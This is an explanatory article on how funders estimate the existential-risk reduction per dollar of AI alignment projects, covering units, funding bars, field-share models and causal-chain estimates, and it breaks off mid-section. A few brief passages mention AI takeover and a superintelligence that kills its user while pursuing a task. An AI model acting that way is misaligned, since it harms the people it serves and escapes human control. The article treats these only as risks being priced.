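# Back-of-the-envelope estimates of how much AI alignment projects reduce existential risk, and whether funders should ask for them

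## What a risk-reduction estimate is and why a funder might want one

A risk-reduction estimate is a short calculation of how much a project lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, and at what cost. Some philanthropic funders and researchers make these estimates for projects in AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. The result is usually a very small probability per million dollars, which a funder can compare with the results for other projects.

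A funder with $2 million might receive two applications, each for the whole sum. One team wants to build a test that detects when AI models give answers they could have identified as false. The other wants to train engineers to do safety research. A health charity choosing between two projects would look up what similar ones had achieved. The AI funder has no such record to consult, because an existential catastrophe happens at most once. If it happens, there may be nobody left to keep records, and if it doesn't, nobody can tell which project, if any, prevented it.

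Some data exist on intermediate outcomes. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. The figure appears in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field. But it doesn't show how much those careers reduce existential risk. Someone has to guess, and a risk-reduction estimate records that guess.

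### What kind of risk, and what kind of probability

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator to do so, killing the person who asked. A Nazi-style empire that fell after ten years would be horrible but would not count, because humanity could eventually recover.

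The probability in question is a degree of belief. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had some reason to think it might happen. Likewise, a funder who writes "10% risk" for AI is reporting somebody's belief based on present evidence, and another well-informed person may write 1% or 50% without making an arithmetic mistake.

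Suppose a funder in 1945 had paid for a better calculation of whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The result might have raised the risk estimate instead of lowering it. Judged beforehand, the grant would have reduced the risk only if bad news would have led someone to call off the test. Much alignment research also measures a danger, so its value depends on what people do with the measurement.

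### The calculation

A back-of-the-envelope calculation, or BOTEC, combines a few guessed or measured quantities into a rough answer. The EA Forum's reference page on the method, *Fermi estimate*, describes the goal as an answer within about a factor of ten of the true value.

Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) covers global health and animal welfare grants, not AI, but it shows how an estimate works when the data are good. Its example is a trial of a cheap statin as an added treatment for tuberculosis. Staff started with 5.5 million patients who might benefit and assumed that 60% would take the drug. About 6% of treated patients die, and the staff guessed that the statin would cut that death rate by a tenth. That would prevent nearly 20,000 deaths a year and save about 540,000 years of healthy life, which Coefficient Giving values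 at $100,000 each. The staff assumed that the grant would bring the treatment forward by one year, for a social value of $54 billion. They multiplied this by a 40% chance of success, divided by $7 million in costs, and got a return of about 3,000 times the money spent.

More than a year later, the same staff thought the chance of success should have been nearer 30% and the speed-up nearer three years. One input had changed by a factor of three, even in a field where people count the deaths and a larger trial can eventually settle whether the drug works. An estimate for an alignment project has the same form, but there are no death counts to draw on and no trial that can settle whether the project works.

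In its barest form it looks like this:

> risk reduction per dollar = (R₀ − R₁) / C

R₀ is the existential risk without the project, R₁ is the risk with it, and C is the project's cost. To use invented numbers, suppose the funder puts the risk at 10% without the lie-detection test and 9.999% with it. Then R₀ − R₁ is 0.001 percentage points, or ten chances in a million. If the project costs $2 million, it reduces the risk by five chances in a million per million dollars.

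Estimators tend to guess a project's effect on AI risk directly, because nobody knows the risk to the nearest thousandth of a percentage point, which makes it impractical to subtract a forecast with the project from one without it. They multiply the chance that the project works by the chance that AI developers adopt the result, and so on for each further step needed to prevent a catastrophe.

R₀ is the risk if the funder says no, not today's risk. Another funder may then say yes, or another team may do the same work a year later. The *counterfactual effect* of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. The one-year speed-up in the tuberculosis example is a counterfactual effect, because the staff assumed that the treatment would have come anyway. Coefficient Giving gives a simpler example of a fundraising group, under the pseudonym Giving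 Ground, that spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000 for effective charities. A survey of donors suggested that 15% of the money came from people who already knew about effective giving, so the staff subtracted 15%, which lowered the return from $2.67 to $2.27 for each dollar spent.

C needs similar care. The funder needs to know the *marginal effect*, meaning what the next dollar adds, which can differ greatly from the average effect of all the dollars so far. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to the programme that became MATS, then a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year. That early grant may have been one of the best in the field, and it raises the average return on everything MATS has ever received, but it is irrelevant to what another $250,000 would do there now. Coefficient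 Giving describes its traditional approach as "marginalist", meaning that it should move a dollar from one of its funds to another if the dollar would do more good there.

### Why the estimate needs a subtraction

*Alignment work* aims at making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. The lie-detection test is an example. *Capabilities work* makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the goal; a training method that improves a model's programming would be an example. The trouble is that a single project can be both. If the test works, a company may use it to make its models more reliable, sell more of them, and spend the revenue on building stronger ones. Dangerous AI then arrives sooner, with less time to prepare for it. The added risk from this is the project's acceleration cost, and what remains of the benefit after subtracting it is the *differential risk reduction*:

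> differential risk reduction per dollar = (B − A) / C

B is the safety benefit and A is the harm from acceleration. Strictly, the first formula already covers both, since R₁ should include every effect of the project, good or bad. In practice, people think about the benefit they are paying for and forget the rest, and a separate term for acceleration makes it harder to overlook.

Subtracting the risk that a project adds by accelerating AI can change a funder's decision. Suppose the test lowers existential risk by ten in a million but adds four through acceleration, while the training programme lowers it by eight and adds one, because a few of its graduates will end up building stronger models. The test has the larger benefit, but the training programme has the larger net reduction, seven in a million against six. If the test added two instead of four, its net reduction would be eight and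 it would be the better choice. The decision therefore depends on a number that the funder may never have thought to ask about. If the test added twelve, it would increase risk overall and would not be worth funding at any price.

The word "differential" comes from the same 2002 paper. Bostrom doubted that bans could hold back a technology with large commercial potential, so he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, reasoning that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later and that it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

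That last item is a reason to doubt that the sign of an effect is obvious. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would consider work on superintelligence protective. Among other examples, he discusses a missile shield, which seems purely defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. When he raises such examples, people often tell him that the answer is obvious, and then disagree about what it is. Rather than reject the idea, Nielsen asks for regular re-evaluation by independent people. For a grant, this would mean that the applicant's own view of A is not enough.

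*Elicitation*, which means getting more out of an existing model through better prompts, tools or some further training, is almost by definition both alignment and capabilities work. The *elicitation overhang* is the gap between what a model does in ordinary use and what better elicitation could get from it. For example, a model has an overhang in accounting if it gets a company's accounts wrong when asked in one line, but gets them right when given a spreadsheet and time to check its work. People disagree about whether safety researchers should hurry to draw out this unused ability for their own work. Even people who like the general idea still have work to do before they can fund it. Coefficient Giving says there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and an actual funding plan.

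### How much money is at stake

AI safety philanthropy has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

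Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best overview of the other funders. Manifund, itself a small funder, last updated it on November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
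| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders together | about 17 | about 53 |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but these totals are loose. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and the foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, which have a different scope.

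Still, the totals give a sense of scale for the tiny probabilities above. Suppose, for illustration, that $1.85 billion of spending lowers existential risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 chances in a million. That is between five and six chances in a million for each million dollars. The invented lie-detection test, at five before any subtraction, would then be slightly below average. If the whole year's spending lowers risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the same test would look about nine times as good as the average project, and the funder should wonder whether its estimate is too high.

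### Why anyone would want the number

The main reason to make an estimate, even though every input is a guess, is that the funder has to choose between projects anyway. Giving $2 million to the test and not to the training programme already implies a belief about which of them does more. If the numbers are written down, a colleague who disagrees can point to the figure of four for the harm from acceleration and argue for two, which is more useful than debating whose project feels more promising.

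Another argument for the marginalist approach is humility. A funder with a grand plan tends to look for grantees who fit the plan. Coefficient Giving argues that a funder who supports whatever clears the bar for cost-effectiveness can still fund an applicant who knows the problem better than the funder does. The best reason not to rely too heavily on this rule is that a calculation can only rank proposals that someone has thought of. According to the same letter, many of Coefficient Giving's best grants went to organisations that did not exist until its staff found a founder or helped set them up. Even in global health, where it has far better data, Coefficient Giving treats a BOTEC as one consideration among several.

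Funders and applicants still need to know what such an estimate shows and who should have to produce it. Who should produce it depends a good deal on the size of the grant. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, its largest AI safety grant so far. BlueDot Impact, which gives fast grants to individuals and new projects, had by Manifund's count made 1,276 of them for $9.15 million in all, or about $7,000 each. A week of careful modelling would cost almost nothing compared with the Resolution grant, but it could use up a good part of a $7,000 one. Having the funder do the work instead would take staff time, which Coefficient Giving names as the main limit on how much it can do.

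## Choosing a unit and a funding bar

The hypothetical lie-detection test lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and a microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, so the test's effect is also a tenth of a basis point, or ten microdooms. These units differ only in size, so an estimator can pick whichever gives readable numbers. Basis points work well for large programmes. Microdooms suit smaller efforts, and some estimators use them for a single researcher's work.

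Plain percentages are easy to misread. If the risk of an AI takeover is 40%, a "1% reduction" could mean a fall of one percentage point, to 39%, or a fall of one hundredth of the risk, to 39.6%. The first is two and a half times as large as the second. If the risk is only 1%, the first is a hundred times as large.

People also disagree about whether to write the ratio as dollars per basis point or basis points per dollar. A figure like "$100 million per basis point" is easy to picture because it looks like a price, but averaging such figures across grants can give the wrong answer. Suppose a funder spends $100 million at $50 million per basis point and another $100 million at $200 million per basis point. The average of the two prices is $125 million, but the funder has bought 2.5 basis points for $200 million, which is $80 million each. In basis points per $100 million, the two grants score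 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 is correct.

### A unit for the whole future

Some projects would make a good future better without making a catastrophe less likely, and a count of microdooms leaves out this benefit. In 2026 an adviser to donors proposed a unit that includes it. On its scale, 100 is the expected value of the future as things stand, and 0 is the expected value if the Sun exploded now. A "1% future-improvement" is a move from 100 to 101.

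To convert a cut in risk into this unit, suppose that AI has a 40% chance of taking over and that a takeover would leave the future worthless. Call the value of a future without a takeover V. The expected value is then

> 60% × V + 40% × 0 = 0.60V

A project that cuts the takeover risk by one percentage point, to 39%, raises the expected value to 0.61V. As a share of the starting value, the gain is

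> (0.61V − 0.60V) / 0.60V = 1% / 60% ≈ 1.7%

V cancels, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how good the future would be. By the same method, eliminating the entire 40% risk would increase the future's expected value by about 67%.

The conversion depends on the starting risk. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is a future-improvement of 1.1% if the risk starts at 10%, and 5% if it starts at 80%, because one point is a larger share of a small chance of survival. Two people can therefore agree on how many microdooms a project averts and still give it different amounts of future-improvement.

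The calculation also assigns no value to an AI takeover. If a future under AI control kept a quarter of V, the same percentage point would be worth about 1.1% instead of 1.7%. The adviser wasn't sure that zero was right, or even whether a takeover would be better or worse than the Sun exploding, because the AI might use up parts of the universe that aliens would otherwise have put to better use.

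| Unit | Size of one unit | Effect of the lie-detection test |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage point | 1% absolute | 0.001 |
| Basis point | 0.01% absolute | 0.1 |
| Microdoom | 0.0001% absolute | 10 |
| 1% future-improvement, if total risk is 40% | 0.6 percentage points | 0.0017 |
| 1% future-improvement, if total risk is 10% | 0.9 percentage points | 0.0011 |

A funder choosing between the lie-detection test and the training programme can leave both estimates in microdooms. Converting them would multiply both by the same factor, so it couldn't change their ranking. The conversion is useful for comparing either one with something like a project to help humanity make wiser decisions after it has built advanced AI safely.

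### What a bar is for

A funding bar is the minimum risk reduction per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. When SoGive, which advises donors, published a post on such thresholds, a reader asked why a funder needs one, rather than ranking the projects and funding them from the best down until the money runs out. The reply was that if few projects are good enough this year, the funder can save the remaining money for better ones later.

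So every grant competes with grants the funder might make later. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained the reasoning in a January 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If a funder takes the best opportunities first, the last dollar it gives should do the least good. Each dollar spent today leaves one less for that final grant. The funder should therefore support everything that does more good per dollar than the last dollar would, and save the rest of its money.

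It is hard to know what the last dollar will buy. Cotra expected the number of good opportunities in AI safety to peak five or ten years before AI transforms the world. Before that peak, few people would be ready to do the work, and after it, there might be so much money in the field that another dollar would add little. A funder who shares that view has less reason to save, at least once the peak period has begun.

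### The published figures

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend a very large sum on reducing existential risk without wasting it. In global health, it already had GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people and could use more money than Open Philanthropy had. Cotra looked for an equivalent for existential risk and chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens, including vaccines that work against whole families of viruses and tools to detect an outbreak on site.

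She assumed the world would develop these abilities eventually and the money would bring them forward by several months or a year. The benefit is then some fraction of the existential risk from pandemics during that time. For illustration, suppose this risk is one basis point a year, the new abilities would halve it, and $10 billion would bring them forward by one year. The money would then reduce existential risk by half a basis point, which is $20 billion per basis point.

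Cotra's own answer came to the same rate. She put it at $200 trillion per "world saved", and saving a world means reducing risk by 10,000 basis points. She pointed out that $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output at the time. But she meant the figure to be conservative, and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

In November 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang asked how much it would be rational to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point, and gave tentative answers. Zhang was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million per basis point, and leaned towards paying up to $300 million if the opportunity wouldn't last. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned slightly against full funding but would have paid for more research or a small start. Zhang would not have funded projects at well above $10 billion per basis point.

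Zhang reached the $100 million figure by working backwards from a project that people in the field had recently come to think was worth funding. Zhang then adjusted the result because they suspected they had been too optimistic about the project and expected more money to reach the field. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that these were rough guesses, that others should not rely on them for large decisions, and that the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower.

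Even the original version applied only to estimates that would hold up under scrutiny, a condition that is hard for small grants to meet. At $100 million per basis point, a $7,000 grant would have to lower existential risk by seven in a billion to meet the bar. Zhang doubted that anyone could make a solid estimate of such a small reduction, except perhaps in an area like asteroid defence, where the total risk is fairly well known.

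The adviser who proposed the future-improvement unit in 2026 also set a reference rate of 1% future-improvement per $5 billion. A project that does twice as much per dollar scores 2x. The $5 billion figure is arbitrary. The adviser chose it because it puts many decent projects between 1x and 20x, so 1x is a reference point and not a recommended bar. The adviser would apply different bars to different kinds of money, since a dollar for a nonprofit from a large donor is much easier to raise than a dollar of political contributions from a small donor.

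The adviser also converted the two older figures. The Open Philanthropy calculation is

> (100% / $200 trillion) ÷ (1% / $5 billion) = 0.0025

For Zhang's figure the adviser assumed a total existential risk of 45%, which makes one basis point worth 0.0182% future-improvement:

> (0.0182% / $100 million) ÷ (1% / $5 billion) ≈ 0.9

| Figure | Date | Cost of one basis point | Microdooms per $1 million | Multiple of the 2026 rate |
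|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's lower bound | about 2020 | $20 billion | 0.005 | 0.0025x |
| Zhang's bar for ordinary projects | 2021 | $100 million | 1 | 0.9x |
| Zhang's bar for urgent projects | 2021 | $300 million | 0.33 | 0.3x |
| Reference rate of 1% future-improvement per $5 billion | 2026 | about $83 million, if total risk is 40% | 1.2 | 1x |

The lie-detection test, at five microdooms per million dollars, would clear every line of this table before any subtraction for acceleration.

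### Why the figures are so far apart

Open Philanthropy's figure is 200 times Zhang's in dollars per basis point, mostly because the two answer different questions. Zhang was trying to set the threshold at which funders should start approving projects, while Cotra estimated a lower bound on the value of the last dollar. A funder who trusts Cotra's estimate can turn down a project that costs $50 billion per basis point, because the pandemic research would be a better use of the money. But the estimate doesn't justify approving a project at $1 billion per basis point, since the last dollar may do far better than the lower bound.

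The gap in the last column is about 360 times, rather than 200, because of the assumed level of risk. A world saved from a pandemic could still lose its future to AI, so in the 2026 conversion a one-percentage-point cut in pandemic risk is worth only about 1% of the future. The same cut in total existential risk is worth 1.82% when total risk is 45%. This discrepancy matters much less than the difference between a floor and a bar.

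The year matters more. The adviser suggested that a dollar in late 2021 might have been worth four times as much to this field as a dollar at the start of 2026, which would lower Zhang's $100 million bar from 0.9x to about 0.2x. The factor of four is a guess about how much good a dollar can do, not a measure of consumer price inflation, and the adviser warned that it varies with the area and the funder's skill. Some fall in the good a dollar can do is plausible, because AI safety philanthropy has grown fast and the cheapest opportunities tend to be funded first.

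Funders can also easily confuse average cost with marginal cost. One person who answered Zhang's question estimated how existential risk would change if the effective altruism movement, which provides much of this funding, lost some of its roughly $50 billion. They guessed that losing all of it would raise the risk from 10% to 17%, while losing only $2 billion would raise it to 10.13%. On those guesses, reducing risk by one basis point costs about $71 million on average, but $154 million at the margin. The 2026 adviser thought that average spending is generally between 1.5 and 50 times as cost-effective as marginal spending. At the upper end of that range, a funder who used the average as a bar would reject nearly everything.

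Even people answering the same question in the same year gave figures from about $25 million to $1 billion per basis point. The wording of the question had some effect. One respondent first estimated that $50 million of well-directed money could comfortably buy a basis point. They then considered taking $100 million from existing organisations in exchange for one basis point, thought it would be a terrible trade, and halved their estimate to $25 million. A funder setting a bar could usefully ask the question both ways.

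A commenter on the SoGive post was far more optimistic, arguing that work to slow down AI could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point. As a rough check, if all of the $1.85 billion or so that AI safety funders expected to give in 2026 reduced existential risk at that rate, the risk would fall by more than 18 percentage points in a year. A few small projects might achieve that rate, but the field as a whole surely doesn't. At Zhang's $100 million per basis point, the same spending would lower the risk by just under a fifth of a percentage point.

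### What society would pay

Economists also price risk by what people will pay to stay alive. Jones (2025) notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they design safety policies. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, avoiding that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. This is more than annual US economic output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the 10 or 20 years in which the catastrophe might happen, that amount could justify spending 5–10% of national income every year, even if we place no value on future generations.

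Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output when facing a death rate of roughly 0.3%. But willingness to pay justifies spending only if the spending works, so Jones builds a model in which a 1% risk can be cut by at most half, and spending one year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. With ten years to prepare, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year. Across ten million runs with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it.

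The 15.8% is hard to accept even on Jones's own assumptions. Over ten years it adds up to more than one and a half years of GDP, yet the same draft values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. The simple argument from $100,000 per person is more convincing. The model also provides no evidence on how well safety spending works, which is the number an alignment funder most needs. Jones picks it from a wide range.

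On the same valuation, one basis point is worth $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $340 billion in all, which is 3,400 times Zhang's bar. Adopting the $340 billion figure would be a mistake for a philanthropist, because it is the most that society should be willing to pay, and a funder with a limited budget has cheaper ways to do good. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the $10 million in Jones's calculation.

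The $5,000 figure can also be used to set a bar. With 8 billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk is 800,000 expected deaths. GiveWell's charities could prevent that many for $4 billion, if they could grow that far at the same cost, so a donor who cares only about people alive today should pay no more than about $4 billion per basis point. Open Philanthropy's lower bound works out to $25,000 per life, which is too high by this standard. Zhang's bar works out to $125 per life, so a grant that just met it would still break even if its estimated risk reduction were 40 times too high, which is quite possible for estimates this uncertain.

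Donors can justify paying more than $4 billion for a basis point if they also value future generations, or if they expect extinction soon, because a child saved from malaria would then gain only a few years of life. But they should not pay billions for a basis point if other AI projects offer one for $100 million.

Jones's argument is better suited to governments. An agency that already pays $10 million per life saved for safer roads has little reason to refuse to reduce the risk from AI at a lower cost per life, and it usually can't spend the money on malaria nets abroad instead.

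## Estimating how far a project lowers the risk

The figure of ten microdooms for the lie-detection test is invented, but a funder with a real proposal has to estimate the safety benefit, B. People who have tried usually start with a broader guess, such as how much the whole field achieves or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and then estimate the project's share. Most leave out the harm from faster AI progress.

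### Dividing the field's effect among its members

In 2023 an estimator tried to work out how much one more AI safety professional lowers existential risk. The estimator put the size of the field at 350 people. Suppose that increasing it to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms. If every newcomer contributes equally, then

> benefit per person = total risk reduction / number of extra people
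>
> 100,000 / (10,000 − 350) ≈ 10 microdooms

A funder can divide this estimate by the cost of employing the person to get a rate. If a ten-year career costs $200,000 a year, for example, ten microdooms would cost $2 million. That is five microdooms per million dollars, the same rate as for the lie-detection test.

The newcomers probably wouldn't contribute equally, because the people who arrive first can take the most promising problems. The estimator therefore also tried a model in which the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, and a field of 100,000 people lowers the risk by 20 points. This formula reproduces the published answer:

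> total reduction with N people = 20% × ln(N + 1) / ln(100,001)

The 351st person lowers the risk by 49 microdooms, more than in the simple version, because the curve climbs fastest at the start. On the same curve, the first 350 people lower the risk by about ten percentage points, or an average of 291 microdooms each, so the next person lowers it by only 17% as much as the average person before them. The next person's contribution also falls quickly as the field grows, to 16 microdooms with 1,100 people, a count from 2025.

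The estimate also depends on the baseline used in the assumption. The 20 points are the difference between having no field and having 100,000 people in it. If they were the difference between having 350 people and having 100,000, the same kind of curve would give 101 microdooms for the next person.

The estimator also allowed for unequal researchers. In this model, the existing 350 people together lower the risk by ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, which averages 286 each. The most productive tenth account for 90% of the reduction. The published median is 31, and even a researcher at the 90th percentile averts only 269, less than the average. These percentiles look somewhat too high. An exact Pareto distribution, the usual curve for this kind of inequality, would have the same average but put the median at 25 and the 90th percentile at 118. If the model is roughly right, a funder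 should care much more about who a project will hire than about how many.

The 286 is also an average over people already in the field, so it doesn't measure what the next hire would add. After a reader raised the same objection to *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (Taylor 2022), Taylor added a correction. It depends on how much of the field's effect would be lost if the field were half as large, and it assumes that each extra researcher adds a little less than the one before, along an exponential curve. If halving the field would lose 20% of its effect, the next person is worth about 18% of the average, compared with about 65% if halving would lose 40%. The loss from halving is still a guess, but people who know the field can at least argue about it.

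A calculation from 2026 gave a far smaller result. A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania built a calculator to help choose between a career in AI safety and a career in business with large donations to charity. The student put the risk at 0.75%, while the 2023 models assume more than 20%. The student also expected to have only 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. Because junior researchers produce less than senior ones, the student counted those years as 1.7, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. The student treated only 30% of the work as counterfactual, because someone just as good might otherwise take the job.

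The published result is in money. The career would do as much good as $13.6 million given to the charities that GiveWell recommends. At the student's figure of $4,000 per life, that is 3,400 lives, out of 90 billion present and future people at stake, which works out to about 0.04 microdooms. Working backwards, the whole field must lower the risk by about 15% of its starting value:

> 0.75% × 15% × (1.7 / 15,000) × 30% ≈ 0.04 microdooms

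| Calculation | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|
| 2023, equal shares | 10 |
| 2023, diminishing returns | 49 |
| 2023, unequal researchers, median | 31 |
| 2023, unequal researchers, average | 286 |
| 2026, student's calculator | 0.04 |

The 2023 estimator concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom under every model. The student's answer was about a twenty-fifth of that. The student still favoured AI safety over giving $5 million a year to global health, because the calculation included so many future people.

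The weakest input in all these versions is the effect of the whole field. The student's 15% corresponds to about three doublings of all the research done so far, with each doubling cutting the risk by 5%. The 5% came from the low end of a range someone suggested in a forum comment, and the student admitted that nobody had measured it.

Another estimator, after a couple of hours' work, gave a low guess of a 1% chance that the field lowers the risk by one percentage point. Shared among 10,000 researchers, that is 0.01 microdooms each. The same person's best guess was a 50% chance of five percentage points, shared among 2,500 researchers, which is ten microdooms each. The two results differ by a factor of 1,000, mostly because the guesses about the field's total effect are so far apart.

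### Multiplying along a causal chain

A funder can avoid guessing the effect of the whole field by multiplying through the steps by which a particular project would prevent a catastrophe:

> benefit = P(first step) × P(next step, given the first) × … × change in the chance of a good outcome

The best-documented example comes from Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Most of the work is about how to compare grants with each other, but Sempere also tried a direct estimate for GovAI, a research group on AI governance then based at Oxford. It used these numbers:

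- a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens
- a 90% chance that the builder is DeepMind, if it happens in Britain
- a 50% chance that things go well without GovAI, and 55% with it

The calculation should then be

> 12% × 30% × 90% = 3.24%
>
> 3.24% × 5 percentage points = 0.162 percentage points

That is 16.2 basis points, or 1,620 microdooms. Sempere's published answer is 0.081%, half as much. Sempere probably multiplied every number on the list, including the initial 50%, which gives 12% × 30% × 90% × 50% × 5% = 0.081%. But the shift of five percentage points is already measured from that 50%. Multiplying by 50% would be right if GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome by 5% of its value, from 50% to 52.5%.

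Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 1–30%, 10–50% and 80–100% for the three probabilities, and 0.1 to 10 points for GovAI's effect. The published average is 0.52%, which becomes 0.72% later in the same text. Neither seems right. If the ranges are 90% intervals of a lognormal distribution, as Sempere describes them, the averages multiply to

> 9% × 25% × 89% × 2.6 points ≈ 0.052 percentage points

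The 0.52% therefore seems to have a misplaced decimal point. Sempere wrote that using ranges had raised the estimate about sixfold, but using ranges should have lowered it to about a third of the corrected 0.162.

Correcting these mistakes doesn't change whether the grant in the experiment meets Linch Zhang's bar of $100 million per basis point. At that bar, Sempere's 0.72% would be worth $7.2 billion and the corrected 0.052% about $520 million, while the grant was for $429,770. To meet the bar, it would have needed to raise the chance of a good outcome by only 0.0013 percentage points in the scenario where DeepMind builds AGI in Britain before 2030.

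It may not hold if the guess about GovAI's effect is wrong. Sempere estimated five points mainly because Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Having someone in that position seems useful, but the job title is very weak evidence of whether the effect is five points, half a point or a thousandth of a point. Sempere called the method very crude and thought a better estimate could be anywhere from below 0.5 to above five points.

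One reader of a draft thought the whole calculation was too optimistic and trusted it even less than most BOTECs. The reader's main complaint was that it left out field-building (bringing people into AI governance and training them), which the reader thought was how GovAI does most of its good. The reader believed that GovAI saw its work the same way.

The complaint is a good one, even though leaving out a useful channel should make an estimate too low and so can't explain why this one is too high. The chain credits GovAI with influence at one company, and a sceptic can reasonably say that this influence is much weaker than five points. A defender can reply that GovAI's alumni also work in governments and other companies, and that the chain ignores the other 96.76% of possible futures. If both are right, the number has little to do with how GovAI reduces risk. A better estimate would add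 the result of a separate chain for field-building, without counting the same people twice.

A chain can also be very short. The adviser who proposed the future-improvement unit in 2026 gave the example of a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise unlimited money. Suppose that a US government that handled AI safety very well from now on would cut the risk of AI takeover by 30 percentage points, and that a $50 million super PAC gets 0.1% of the way there. The super PAC would then lower the risk by 0.03 points, or 300 microdooms, which is six per million dollars. With only two inputs, it is easy to see which assumptions to dispute. But the 0.1% has to account for whether the candidates win, keep their promises and pass laws that work, which a longer chain would estimate separately.

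### Starting from the whole field's budget

The same adviser also estimated what the next dollar does for AI safety nonprofits in general. Like the 2023 estimator, the adviser began with the effect of the whole field, but divided by money instead of people and adjusted for diminishing returns explicitly. The adjustment is an *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in the field's effect when its budget grows by 1%:

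> marginal benefit per dollar = elasticity × total benefit / total budget

The adviser supposed that a year of work by these nonprofits costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of takeover by 0.8 points, or 8,000 microdooms. The average is eight microdooms per million dollars. The adviser then supposed that 1% more money, or $10 million, would add 0.1% more value, so the elasticity is 0.1:

> 0.1% × 8,000 microdooms = 8 microdooms for $10 million
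>
> = 0.8 microdooms per $1 million

The adviser's original calculation was in future-improvement and included another benefit. If the same work also makes a future without a takeover 0.6% better, the total is

> 0.8 × 1.67% + 0.6% ≈ 2%
>
> (2% × 0.1% / $10 million) ÷ (1% / $5 billion) = 1x

About 30% of the value in this example therefore comes from making good futures better.

An elasticity of 0.1 means the next dollar does a tenth as much good as the average one. The adviser thought returns would diminish because the best people and projects already have funding. The funders also can't take all the credit, since the people they pay could have done something else useful. But the adviser presented the numbers as an illustration, mixing real beliefs with placeholders.

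One way to judge an elasticity is to imagine a large change in the budget. If the elasticity stayed at 0.1 as the budget shrank, halving the budget would reduce the field's effect by only about 7%. Someone who expects a 30% loss would use an elasticity of about 0.5, and the next million dollars would then avert four microdooms instead of 0.8. The 2023 model with diminishing returns has an elasticity of 0.17, close to the adviser's figure, but this is weak support because the model's logarithmic form was only an assumption.

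The elasticity method can't be used to compare the lie-detection test with the training programme, because it assigns both the field's marginal rate. It is more useful as a baseline. If additional funding averts an average of 0.8 microdooms per million dollars and the lie-detection test supposedly averts five, the applicant is claiming to be about six times better than a typical new project. This might be true, but the funder should ask why.

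### Guessing a chance of success and an effect

When nobody can describe the steps between a project and a safer world, an estimator can still guess how likely it is to succeed and how much success would help:

> benefit = P(success) × risk reduction if it succeeds

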